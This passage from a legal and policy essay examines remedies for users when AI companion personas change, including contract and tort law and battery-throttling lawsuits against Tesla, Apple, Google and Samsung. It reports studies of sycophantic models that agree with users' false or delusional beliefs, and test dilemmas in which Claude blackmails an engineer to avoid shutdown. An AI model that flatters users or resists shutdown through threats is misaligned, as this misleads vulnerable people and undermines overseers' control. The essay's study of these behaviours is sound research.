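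The economic loss rule prevents people from using negligence or product liability to recover purely financial losses. They generally have to show an injury to a person or to property other than the product. Courts adopted the rule mainly because buyers and sellers can divide financial risks by contract, and because one careless act could otherwise create almost unlimited liability. In *Seely v. White Motor* (1965), the buyer of a truck that bounced violently recovered his payments and lost profits because the maker had broken an express warranty. But California's Supreme Court said that strict product liability would not have covered those losses. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the same court held that a homeowner could not sue his bank in negligence for mishandling his requests to change a loan, because the dispute arose from their contract.

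Someone who spends 250 hours rewriting prompts after losing GPT-4o has a financial loss of this kind. They would normally have to sue under the contract, which caps damages.

A user might try to avoid the rule by arguing that an update destroyed other property, such as saved conversations or a character they had written. Users own their characters under Character.AI's terms, which supports this argument. But a private character probably has almost no market value, and a change in the model's manner leaves the text intact.

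Fraud claims offer a better way around the economic loss rule. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), California's Supreme Court allowed a buyer to recover in tort from a supplier that had falsely certified that its parts met the agreed specification. In *Rattagan v. Uber* (2024), the court held that concealing facts while performing a contract can also support a tort claim in some circumstances. A company could face such a claim if it promised subscribers that their companion would stay while secretly planning to remove it.

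### Damages for emotional distress

Grief is not a financial loss, so different rules determine whether a user can recover damages for it. Courts rarely award damages for distress over a broken contract. In *Erlich v. Menezes* (1999), careless building work left a couple's dream house leaking badly. California's Supreme Court let them recover the cost of repairs but nothing for their distress, although such distress is easy to foresee.

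The court recognised exceptions for contracts that directly concern a person's emotional welfare. Its examples included a mortuary that failed to preserve a body, a jeweller that lost heirlooms after learning of their sentimental value, and gambling clubs that broke a promise to a man to keep out his gambling-addicted wife. A Replika subscriber could argue that a contract for a companion "who cares" belongs in this group, since the company sells emotional support. The argument is weaker for ChatGPT, which most people use for practical tasks. No court appears to have applied these exceptions to a chatbot.

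In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), California's Supreme Court held that there is no general duty to avoid negligently causing emotional distress. The claimant must show that the defendant broke some other legal duty, or took on a duty that concerned the claimant's emotional condition. The company behind a companion app may have taken on such a duty. A user would also have to prove serious distress, meaning more than a reasonable person could be expected to cope with. Some states are stricter, such as Florida, which generally requires a physical impact or physical symptoms.

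The law on pets makes a successful claim less likely. Only a pet scored higher than Replika in the survey of expected mourning, yet in *McMahon v. Craig* (2009) a California appeals court refused to award a dog's owner damages for distress or lost companionship after alleged veterinary malpractice, or to count the dog's emotional value as part of its value as property. A judge who followed that decision would find it hard to award more for a changed chatbot than for a dead dog. The user's best answer is that the company behind a companion app, unlike the vet, who agreed to treat the dog, agreed to look after the user's own feelings.

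Courts treat deliberate cruelty differently. In *Plotnik v. Meihaus* (2012), a neighbour hit a family's dog with a bat, and a California appeals court allowed damages for the owners' distress. Someone suing for intentional infliction of emotional distress must prove that the defendant acted outrageously and either intended to cause severe distress or recklessly disregarded the risk of causing it. In California, the defendant must also have aimed the conduct at the claimant or known that the claimant was present. An update to millions of accounts isn't aimed at any particular user. A provider that switched off one customer's companion to punish a complaint would be much easier to sue.

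A person who is physically injured can ordinarily recover for the accompanying emotional suffering without meeting the special limits on distress claims. This might help someone who was injured in a suicide attempt after losing an AI companion, but they would still have to show that the provider owed them a duty and caused the injury. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to professional help, distinguishing them from hospitals that had taken a patient into their care. A provider would probably cite this case, and the user would reply that the church, unlike the provider, had not caused the crisis by suddenly withdrawing its support.

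The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not require a physical injury, but it does require a defect. An AI companion whose personality has become colder is not obviously unsafe, and so not obviously defective, even if the change made someone ill.

### What a user could recover

The table applies these rules to a user in California, assuming that the user can get past any arbitration clause.

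| What the user can prove | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A monthly subscriber disliked the new persona | Nothing, or part of one month's fee |
| The company removed an advertised feature from a prepaid plan | Part of the price |
| The change cost the user working time or income | Usually nothing in negligence; a contract claim faces the liability cap |
| The company lied about its plans when it sold the plan | A refund or the extra price paid, and possibly punitive damages |
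| The company sold emotional support, broke a specific promise and caused a diagnosed illness | Possibly damages for distress, without a direct precedent |
| The company's carelessness caused a physical injury | Personal-injury damages, if the user proves duty and causation |

Most users who complained about GPT-4o fall into the first or third row, however real their grief was.

A stronger claimant might have prepaid for a companion that the company marketed for loneliness and promised in writing to keep available for a year. She would have told the company's support staff that she relied on it during a suicidal crisis, and the company would have withdrawn it without warning to save money. Her medical records would show that she was stable before the withdrawal and needed hospital treatment within days. Even she might recover little if the contract capped damages at $100. In *New England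 Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, but that would help her only if she proved that the company meant to harm her or knew that it almost certainly would.

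## Whether a model can be made safer without changing its personality

If a provider can remove a chatbot's harmful behaviour without changing its manner, it has less excuse for taking away a persona that people rely on. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this is partly possible. Some narrow fixes work well on the problem they target, but it is less clear whether they work in untested situations, or whether attached users would still recognise the persona.

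### How training on approval produces flattery

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is about to put his savings into a business that will obviously fail. The table gives three possible replies with invented approval ratings out of ten and shows how their scores change if training also rewards honesty.

| Reply | Approval only | With 2 points for honesty | With 5 points for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
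| Kind, and agrees | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Kind, and disagrees | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Curt, and disagrees | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Suppose a user is wrong about something, and a reply earns three points of approval for being kind and three for agreeing. A model trained on approval alone learns to do both. A small bonus for honesty doesn't change which reply scores highest. A bonus of more than three points makes the kind, honest reply the best-scoring one, without penalizing kindness. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o instead shifted the balance towards approval.

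Real training is messier, partly because the people who rate answers can't always tell which one is right. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, suggest that raters may implicitly reward warmth over correctness. They also suspect that models learn to soften the truth from human conversations, in which people often do so to spare someone's feelings. If that is right, training a model to sound warm could make it flatter users even if the company never rewarded approval.

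### Models trained to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They trained five models, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Then they asked the original models and the warmer versions questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

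The warm models made more errors on all four subjects. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points and varied with what else the user said.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

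Warm models were about 40 per cent more likely than the originals to endorse a false belief. In the researchers' example, a user who feels low says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. People who confide in a companion often write when they feel low.

Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the errors. The warm models gave shorter answers, but the gap fell only to 7.0 points after accounting for length. They refused harmful requests as often as the originals and, apart from the smallest model, did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A company that relied on such tests could miss the problem. Telling models to be warm in the system prompt also tended to increase errors, though less consistently than training did.

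The researchers also trained three of the models on curt, neutral rewrites of the same replies. The cold versions of GPT-4o and Qwen performed about as well as the originals, and a cold version of Llama did somewhat better. A provider therefore can't assume that making a persona colder will make it more accurate. But the original models were ordinary assistants, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of making a companion colder after its provider had made it very affectionate.

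It also tested answers that someone could check, whereas the lawsuits over GPT-4o concern long, intimate conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warmer has this effect. They propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, and leave open whether this would preserve both qualities.

### Adjusting a trait inside the model

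A provider might also reduce sycophancy without retraining. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that a personality trait corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers, called a persona vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that software can find this direction from a plain description of the trait. While the model is running, the software then adjusts the activations in one layer:

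new activations = old activations + α × persona vector

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. The weights stay the same, so the provider can weaken the adjustment or switch it off. The provider can also monitor the direction without changing anything, which could show that a model is becoming more sycophantic.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested whether vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, could reduce sycophancy in two models, Gemma and Qwen. Selected role vectors reduced sycophancy 68 per cent as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector on Gemma and 98 per cent as much on Qwen. The sceptic and judge vectors introduced no errors on 16 factual questions.

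Sixteen questions are too few to rule out side effects, and the effect on the models' general abilities has not been tested. The right value of α also varied from task to task. If a provider pushes a companion towards a judge's outlook, the companion may no longer sound like the one its user knew, even if its factual statements are still correct.

Large providers can use this technique in commercial products. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes documentation for Claude Fable 5 in which Anthropic said it would limit the model's help with AI development through methods such as steering vectors and hidden changes to prompts. Users would not see these safeguards operating. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. The dispute was about capabilities, not personality, but it suggests users may object to a hidden adjustment even when the model keeps its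 name and tone.

### How far a change in character spreads

A provider that retrains a model has to decide how broad a lesson to teach it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared narrow and broad lessons using fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these dilemmas.

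Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well only reduced the rate of misbehaviour to 15 per cent. Training it on replies that also reasoned about ethics reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1 per cent. But training on dilemmas so similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

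Training on a much smaller dataset, in which users faced ethical problems and Claude gave thoughtful advice, did equally well on the dilemmas and better on a broader assessment. In other experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have) and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Some of the stories showed a character setting healthy boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. The benefits of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

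OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of training carried over less in a different model. Training it on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. Neither those documents nor ones about well-behaved AIs made much difference in more realistic chats. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues show that broad effects are possible, but a provider can't rely on getting them.

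This makes it harder to make a model safer without changing its persona. A provider that teaches a companion to keep healthy boundaries will want it to do so in conversations about romance, grief and conspiracy theories, and attached users would then notice the change in all of them. If the training has a narrower effect, more of the persona survives, but the harmful behaviour may also survive in situations the provider did not test. *Teaching Claude Why* measured misconduct and knowledge of the constitution, not whether users found Claude's manner different, so it can't show how often safety and continuity conflict in this way.

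### What OpenAI measured in ChatGPT

OpenAI developed its October 2025 update with more than 170 mental health experts. It tested the August and October versions of GPT-5 on difficult examples and published the scores, which have a maximum of 1.

| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Intent to self-harm | 0.874 | 0.933 |

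These scores do not show how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that, in real use, the update reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65 per cent. Experts who reviewed such conversations found 39 per cent fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. Before the update, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 gave over 25 per cent fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.

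The comparisons with GPT-4o can't show that its warmth was the problem, because GPT-5 differed from it in many other ways. The October update is better evidence, because OpenAI was improving a model already in use. But the scores measure only safety, so a model could get the same scores whether its replies were gentle or stiff.

On 15 August 2025, OpenAI also announced that it had made GPT-5 warmer because users found it too formal, and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The August version in the table has the same date. If it is the warmer one, it handled emotional reliance badly even though it had passed a test for sycophancy. OpenAI later let users adjust ChatGPT's warmth, which makes it harder for the company to argue that safety requires a cold manner.

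The best evidence for a narrow fix comes from a later addition to ChatGPT, which gives the model short summaries of safety-relevant context so that it can recognise risks that the latest message alone would not reveal. According to OpenAI, this improved safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant by 52 per cent in cases involving harm to others and by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the added context.

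That is close to the safer model attached users want, one whose ordinary conversation seems the same. But OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and people judging everyday replies may miss a difference that someone in a two-year relationship with the model would notice. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat a healthy user as a danger.

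### Comparing the fixes

| Fix | What it preserves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | The model, its memory and most ordinary conversation | Delusions that build up without any forbidden content |
| Changed system prompt | The weights and saved history | Habits from training, as in April 2025 |
| Safety summaries | Everyday replies, in OpenAI's tests | Risks that the summaries omit or misdescribe |
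| Steering with a persona vector | The weights; the provider can reverse the change | Untested side effects, perhaps on tone |
| Routing risky chats | The chosen model in other conversations | Risks the router overlooks; continuity when the user is distressed |
| Full retraining | The product's name, interface and saved history | Situations the training does not reach; possibly the old tone everywhere |

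A narrow filter can still remove what people valued most, as many Replika subscribers found in February 2023. A filter would also do little about a chatbot that agrees with a paranoid user for months in polite language. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that it needed to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations.

Routing has a different weakness. The emergencies it is meant to detect are so rare that even an accurate router could switch models mostly by mistake. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01 per cent of messages, or 100 in every million, show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. If a router caught 99 of these 100 and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other messages, it would switch models for about 10,100 messages in every million, and roughly 99 in every 100 switches would be mistakes. The average user might notice little, because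 about 99 per cent of all messages would still go to the usual model. But the mistakes would probably be concentrated in emotional conversations, and people with AI companions have many of those.

A provider can also contain a problem with a quick fix while it prepares a lasting fix, as OpenAI did with a new system prompt in April 2025. Steering or a filter could serve the same purpose.

### A "least disruptive fix" standard

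A "least disruptive fix" standard would require a provider to choose the effective safety update that changes the persona least. No court appears to have imposed this standard on an AI company. The nearest existing rules are California's test for design defects and the EU directive's reference to *necessary* updates. Neither gives users a right to the least disruptive fix, so a legislature would have to create that right or a court would have to extend existing law.

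A court applying the standard could ask three questions:

1. Did the provider have another fix that would have reduced the danger about as much?
2. Could it have introduced that fix as quickly and at a reasonable cost?
3. Would the other fix have preserved much more of what users relied on?

The third question is becoming easier to answer. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 conversations and placed different Claude models on four scales, including one from emotional warmth to rigour. A provider could make similar measurements before and after an update. These measurements would show how the model had changed on average but could miss the loss of one companion's habits, so users' own evidence would still matter.

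Providers may also find it harder to argue that looking for a narrow fix costs too much. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched for ways to correct ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, in small models. It improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten without degrading the models' capabilities. However, a fix for a small model may not work in a large commercial one, and a fix that preserves a model's capabilities may still change its personality.

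The first question is the hardest because, as Kutasov and colleagues found, two fixes can score equally well on the provider's test while one leaves the model more dangerous in situations the test doesn't cover. A user would need the provider's internal results to argue that a narrower fix was just as safe, and experts could reasonably disagree about what those results meant. A judge who looked only at the test that prompted the update would tend to favour fixes that are too narrow.

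Replika's users would have a fairly good case under this standard. Luka partly reversed its change in March 2023, which suggests that a narrower response was possible, though not necessarily on the first day. OpenAI could defend its October 2025 update by citing large measured gains on hard cases, and a user would then have to identify another fix that achieved as much. The standard would not help OpenAI justify retiring GPT-4o in February 2026, because the company did not present that decision as a safety measure. If it had, it could have cited GPT-5's better results, but it would also have had to explain why routing or safety summaries were not enough for GPT-4o.

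Now that providers test several fixes and keep the results, courts could apply a modest version of the standard by asking whether a company ignored a narrower fix that it had already tested and found about as safe. Requiring the company to prove that no less disruptive fix existed would go beyond what current research can establish.

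## Lawsuits over updates made for safety

Tesla, Apple, Google and Samsung have all used software updates to limit products whose batteries were failing or dangerous. These updates are the closest precedents for changing an AI product's persona to protect users, because each company had a reason to act but left customers with less than they had bought. Tesla and Apple paid to settle lawsuits over their updates. Google and Samsung offered customers money or a replacement when they announced theirs, and no court appears to have held either company liable for the update.

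This pattern suggests that companies pay mainly because they hide what an update does and leave customers uncompensated, and much less because of the safety measure itself. The evidence partly supports that, but it comes from only a few cases, most of which settled.

### Tesla's battery limit

Tesla updated its Model S and Model X cars over the air in May 2019, after a Model S caught fire in Hong Kong. In a statement quoted by NBC DFW, the company said it was changing the charging and temperature settings "out of an abundance of caution", to protect the battery and make it last longer. The quoted statement did not mention any loss of range.

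On some cars, the update lowered the battery's maximum voltage, so it stored less energy. According to Green Car Reports, the reduction was about 10 per cent for three months and 7 per cent for another seven, until Tesla restored full capacity in March 2020. David Rasmussen, who had been tracking the battery in his 2014 Model S, lost the equivalent of about 8 kilowatt-hours. He alleged that Tesla told him this was normal wear (Carrier Management, 2019). Tesla replied publicly that a very small percentage of owners might have noticed a small reduction in range, and that it was already sending out updates to address this.

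Rasmussen sued in August 2019. *Class Action*, a page on ClassAction.org, quotes his allegation that Tesla acted "under the guise of 'safety'" to avoid replacing defective batteries under warranty. He argued that if Tesla had been worried about fires, it would have warned the drivers at risk and could have offered them new batteries. InsideEVs' *Class Action Suit Cites 19 Issues With Tesla Software Update* lists his claims, including concealment, breach of warranty and trespass to chattels (interference with someone else's belongings).

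Tesla agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle the lawsuit. The owners of 1,743 Model S cars were to receive $625 each, or about $1.09 million in total. Tesla also promised to maintain software that notifies owners of cars under warranty when the battery may need service. By the time of the settlement, 1,552 of the cars had regained their full voltage and 57 had new batteries. The owners' lawyers called the payment "many times the prorated value" of the lost voltage, but they had reason to praise the deal because they were asking a judge to approve it.

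Judge Beth Labson Freeman approved the settlement in June 2022. Her *Final Approval Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) awarded the lawyers $410,000 for fees and costs and Rasmussen an extra $1,000. One owner, Miles Lewis, objected that he had spent about $10,000 on a larger battery and still had not got his full 300-mile range back. Freeman found his claim unsupported and added that a class settlement cannot cover every member's unusual losses. A court would probably respond the same way to a ChatGPT user who had spent weeks adapting to a new model.

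### Apple's slower iPhones

From late 2015, iPhone owners complained that their phones were switching off with more than 30 per cent of the battery left. An ageing battery can fail to supply the short bursts of current that a processor needs. Apple issued an update that limited those bursts, which prevented shutdowns but slowed the phones, by as much as half according to the owners who sued. The owners did not allege a safety hazard, so the case is more relevant to updates that fix a real fault than to updates that prevent injuries.

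Apple disclosed the slowdown in stages. In January 2017, it told owners only that the first update fixed bugs and improved security. In February it added that the update improved "power management" to avoid unexpected shutdowns. It extended the feature to the iPhone 7 that December, again describing the update as bug fixes and improvements. Independent researchers then published evidence that the updates slowed phones. Apple acknowledged the slowdown on 20 December and gave more detail the following week (Nguyen, 2022, *In re Apple Inc. Device Performance Litigation*). It later offered discounted replacement batteries.

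Owners filed 67 federal lawsuits, which Judge Edward Davila handled together. He dismissed their claims that the batteries were defective, because customers know that batteries wear out. But he let them pursue claims for trespass and under federal and California computer-hacking laws. He reasoned that owners who installed the updates had let Apple into their phones but had not given it permission to slow them down. The February notice did not help Apple at this stage, because it mentioned shutdowns but not slower processors.

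Davila also held that the economic loss rule did not block these claims. That gave the owners a way to sue over a purely financial loss, which most users who lose a persona do not have.

In 2020 Apple agreed to pay between $310 million and $500 million. The standard payment was $25 a phone, but because Apple had to pay at least $310 million in total, each claimant would get more if few people applied. Owners had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that their phone had slowed down. About 3.3 million claims arrived, and the approval rate implied an average payment of at least $128 before lawyers' fees. Subtracting the $80.6 million that Davila first awarded the lawyers would leave an average of about $94.

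The Ninth Circuit set aside Davila's approval in September 2022 because he had presumed the settlement was fair when he should have examined it more strictly. He approved it again in February 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple $310 Million iPhone Battery Deal Gets Judge’s Nod Again* (2023). That August, more than six years after the first update, the owners' lawyers announced that the settlement could be paid out, in Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Appeal Allowing Historic Settlement to be Distributed* (2023).

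Public authorities focused on what Apple had told its customers. In November 2020 Apple agreed to pay $113 million to a group of 34 states, of which California received $24.6 million, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra Announces $113 Million Multistate Settlement Against Apple* (2020). The lesson in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $113 Million Settlement with Apple over iPhone Throttling* (2020) was "don't deceive your customers". The Alaska Attorney General's *State of Alaska Announces $113 Million Settlement with Apple Over iPhone Throttling* (2020) summarises the allegation that Apple concealed the battery problem instead of disclosing it or replacing the batteries.

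French authorities reached a similar view earlier that year. JURIST's *France fines Apple €25 million for slowing old iPhones without warning* (2020) reports that the consumer protection agency called Apple's silence "a misleading commercial practice by omission". Owners could not go back to the earlier software, so some bought new batteries or phones. Apple agreed with the public prosecutor to pay the €25 million and had to post a notice on its website for a month, according to iMore's *Apple fined 25 million euros in France for slowing down older iPhones*. Italy's competition authority had fined Apple €10 million in October 2018, half of it for telling customers too little about their batteries.

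### Agreeing to an update

A later case against Tesla concerned the same distinction between permission to install an update and permission to cause damage. A different group of owners alleged that updates had cut the range of some Model S and Model X cars by at least 20 per cent and left others needing a new battery that cost up to $15,000. Tesla (2024) argued that all the owners had agreed to download the software.

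Judge Jon Tigar of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected much of that defence in his *Order on Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). Assuming the allegations were true, Tesla had not warned owners about the effect on their batteries, so they had not agreed to it. Some owners also said their cars had installed the updates without their permission.

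| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trespass to chattels, California law | Continued for 12 of 13 owners | The updates allegedly reduced the condition or value of their batteries |
| Federal and Californian hacking statutes | Continued for four owners | Only those four had paid for new batteries, and lost value alone did not count |
| Order to stop updates made without consent | Dismissed | Money would be an adequate remedy |

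The owners accused Tesla of profiting from battery replacements, and Tigar did not consider whether a safety reason could have justified the updates. He also refused to consider an order, which is discouraging for users who want a persona back. Those users could argue that money is a poor substitute for a companion, but they would first need a claim that entitled them to a remedy.

Some lawyers think hacking law is poorly suited to these disputes. MTLR's *Stretched Beyond the Breaking Point*, a law review blog post about the iPhone litigation, argues that the 1986 federal statute is too broad and vague and should be replaced. Davila was similarly worried about the statute's reach. He dismissed one of the hacking claims, which depended on Apple having had no right to access the phones, because allowing it would have expanded the statute too far.

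### Google's Pixel phones

Google announced on 6 January 2025 that it would update all Pixel 4a phones two days later, although it had stopped supporting the model in 2023. Consumer Action Taskforce's *Pixel 4a Battery Performance Program*, a page on a consumer wiki, quotes the announcement. Google said the automatic update would improve the "stability" of the battery's performance and admitted that some phones would hold less charge and charge differently. In the quoted passage, Google did not say what would happen without the update, but an Australian recall notice for the phone mentioned a risk of overheating.

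Consumer Action Taskforce's *Google Pixel 4a Battery Performance Program* reports that owners of affected phones could choose a free battery, $50, or a $100 discount on another Pixel. Google called these offers an "appeasement" and ended them on 8 January 2026. Google's *Pixel 4a Battery Performance Program* states that the offers do not replace customers' rights under national law, so a European owner who accepted $50 could presumably still complain that the phone was defective. No court appears to have ruled on the update.

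Google was more direct about its next battery problem. Its *Pixel 6a Battery Performance Program* (2025) announced a mandatory update to reduce the risk of overheating, "which could pose a risk to users". The update would reduce an affected phone's battery capacity and charging performance after 400 charge cycles. A law firm still sought clients through a page titled *Google 6a Phone Slow Charging Update Lawsuit Investigation*, which complains that Google changed people's phones without their "explicit consent". An advertisement for clients is weak evidence that Google did anything unlawful, but it shows that a company can be open about a danger and still be accused of acting without permission.

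### Samsung's Galaxy Note 7

Samsung went further than the others and disabled its customers' phones completely. The batteries in the Galaxy Note 7 could catch fire, and the company stopped making the phone in October 2016. On 9 December Samsung announced that American owners had returned more than 93 per cent of the recalled phones, and that from 19 December an update would stop the rest from charging or working as mobile devices. Owners could still get a refund or exchange, and Samsung and the phone networks promised to notify them in several ways.

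Verizon at first refused to distribute the update because it was concerned that customers with no other phone might be unable to call for help (Fortune, 2016). It changed its mind on 15 December (Pressman, 2016, *Verizon Now Also Decides To Kill Remaining Note 7 Phones*). Someone who relies on an AI companion during a crisis faces a comparable risk if the provider suddenly withdraws it. Samsung could reduce the risk by exchanging the phone, but an AI provider has no replacement as similar to offer.

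### What the companies paid for

| | Tesla, 2019 | Apple, 2017 | Google Pixel 4a, 2025 | Samsung Note 7, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Battery fire | Sudden shutdowns | Overheating | Battery fire |
| What owners lost | Up to 10% of battery voltage for about ten months | Processor speed | Battery capacity and charging performance | The whole phone |
| What the company said at first | Precaution to protect the battery | Bug fixes and security | Less capacity, for "stability" | The phone would stop working |
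| What it offered at first | Nothing known | Nothing known | New battery, $50 or a discount | Refund or exchange |
| Result | $1.5 million settlement | At least $310 million to owners, $113 million to states, fines in Europe | No known ruling | No known ruling on the update |

The French case best supports the idea that companies are penalised for concealment, because the agency there named Apple's silence as the offence. The American states made much the same allegation. Davila's rulings also suggest this, since he let the owners sue over the undisclosed slowdown but not over the ageing batteries that had made it necessary. None of these authorities said that Apple should have let the phones keep shutting down.

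Compensation may protect a company from lawsuits as much as candour does. Rasmussen argued that Tesla had limited the batteries to avoid replacing them, an accusation that is hard to make against a company offering a free battery. Compensation also leaves owners with less to sue over. Google was vague about the danger, but its $50 offer was twice the standard sum that Apple agreed to pay after two years of litigation. Since Google and Samsung both disclosed the effect and offered compensation, their cases can't show which of the two protected them.

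There are other explanations for the pattern. Apple's updates reached tens of millions of phones, which made a class action far more attractive to lawyers than one about a single ageing Pixel model. Samsung was carrying out a recall and had already persuaded most owners to return their phones. The Pixel 4a update is less than two years old, so owners could still sue. The claims that survived against Apple and Tesla depended on a lack of permission, and a company doesn't get permission by announcing a mandatory update. No ruling in these cases decided whether a real danger would excuse the lack of permission.

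The settlements do not show who would have won at trial. Tesla admitted no wrongdoing, and one of Freeman's reasons for approving the deal was the "strong defenses" Rasmussen would have faced. Judges who review a settlement decide whether it is fair to the customers, not whether the company broke the law. The amounts also depend on factors other than blame, such as the cost of a trial and how many people file claims. Apple's claimants were due to receive several times the standard $25 mainly because so few owners applied. Tesla's settlement did not cover injuries or car accidents, so the $625 figure does not indicate what a company might owe someone hurt by an unsafe update.

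### Why a persona is a harder case

Rasmussen could put his battery's loss at 8 kilowatt-hours, and a software engineer compared about 100,000 iPhones to show that Apple's updates had slowed them. Changes to a persona are harder to measure. A persona has no specification to check it against, and researchers can compare its warmth before and after an update only while the provider keeps the old version running. Users of most companion apps have only their old conversations to compare with.

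The owners also possessed their phones and cars. Trespass to chattels protects a person's belongings, and the hacking claims concerned computers inside the owners' devices. A ChatGPT subscriber owns neither the model nor the computers it runs on, so these two claims, which got furthest against Apple and Tesla, would probably fail. Someone who had bought a companion robot outright, with the model stored inside it, would be in a position closer to that of the iPhone owners.

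Repair is also harder for an AI companion than for a phone. A new battery removes the danger and restores the speed the update took away. But if a companion's constant agreement is feeding a user's delusions, restoring the old persona brings the danger back. The provider could look for a narrower fix or refund the subscription, but a $20 refund does much less for an attached user than a new battery does for someone with a slow phone.

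Deception claims carry over to AI products more easily, because rules against misleading customers cover services as well as goods. Suppose a provider retrains a companion to discourage dependency, knows from its tests that the new version is much less affectionate, and announces only "improved safety in sensitive conversations". That resembles Apple's notice of February 2017, which gave the purpose of the update but didn't mention that it slowed phones. But Apple had designed its update to do this, whereas a provider may misjudge how much an update will change a persona, as OpenAI did in April 2025. It would be hard to accuse a company of concealing a change in tone that it had not noticed, unless it had avoided looking for one.

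## Whether liability delays safety updates

Phone and car makers can use the battery settlements as a guide, but AI providers have no such precedent for a changed persona. A provider that expects thousands of users to sue over an abrupt change might leave a harmful persona running long enough to give them notice. How long it waits should depend on the cost of waiting compared with the cost of an immediate change.

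### The cost of waiting and the cost of changing

In an invented example, a companion's persona causes ten serious injuries a month, and each injury causes a loss of $5 million. The provider expects to pay only 20 per cent of that, or $10 million for each month of delay, because many victims never sue and others cannot prove what caused their injury. Changing the persona at once would upset 50,000 users. The provider already plans to retire the persona later, with notice, and would owe users nothing for doing so.

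Suppose each upset user can recover $500, so that an immediate change costs $25 million. If the planned retirement is two months away, waiting costs the provider only $20 million. It waits, and 20 more people suffer serious injuries. An immediate change becomes cheaper only when the retirement is more than two and a half months away:

longest worthwhile wait = (upset users × recovery per user) ÷ (monthly injuries × loss per injury × share the provider pays)

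| Rule | Cost of changing now | Cost of a month's delay | Provider waits if retirement is closer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user recovers $500 | $25 million | $10 million | 2.5 months |
| Each user gets a $20 refund | $1 million | $10 million | 0.1 month (3 days) |
| Provider bears every loss in full | $25 million | $50 million | 0.5 month (15 days) |
| Each user recovers $100 | $5 million | $10 million | 0.5 month (15 days) |

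If $500 is a true measure of each user's distress, as in the third row, waiting does more harm than an abrupt change once the retirement is more than 15 days away, so the $500 rule can make the provider wait five times too long. The $20 refund can make the provider act too soon. If the retirement were nine days away, the provider would change the persona immediately to save $2 million, even though this would cause $25 million of distress to prevent $15 million of injuries. Someone who thinks that no amount of disappointment can justify a serious injury would reject that comparison and want the provider to act at once in every case.

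The $500 rule causes delay because the provider pays for all of its users' loss but only a fifth of the victims'. Awarding users a fifth of their loss, or $100 each, would correct the timing, but a provider that pays only a fifth of both losses has too little reason to prevent either kind of harm. Making the provider pay for every injury in full would also correct the timing, and is closer to the usual theory of liability. Viscusi explains in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that when damages equal the harm, the firm bears the cost of its unsafe products and has a reason to make safer ones.

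Under current American law, a provider's liability is much closer to the $20 refund than to the $500 award, but the provider has other costs to consider. Defending a class action it expects to win might cost $5 million, which would justify another half month of delay. It could also lose $12 million in revenue if all 50,000 users cancel when they would otherwise have paid $20 a month for another year. If advance notice would persuade half of them to stay, waiting would save $6 million, enough to justify an 18-day delay even without a lawsuit.

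Waiting also costs the provider more once it knows about the injuries, because a jury may award punitive damages against a company that consciously ignored a danger. If punitive damages raised the provider's share from 20 to 50 per cent, the provider could justify waiting no more than a month, even under the $500 rule.

### Studies of manufacturers

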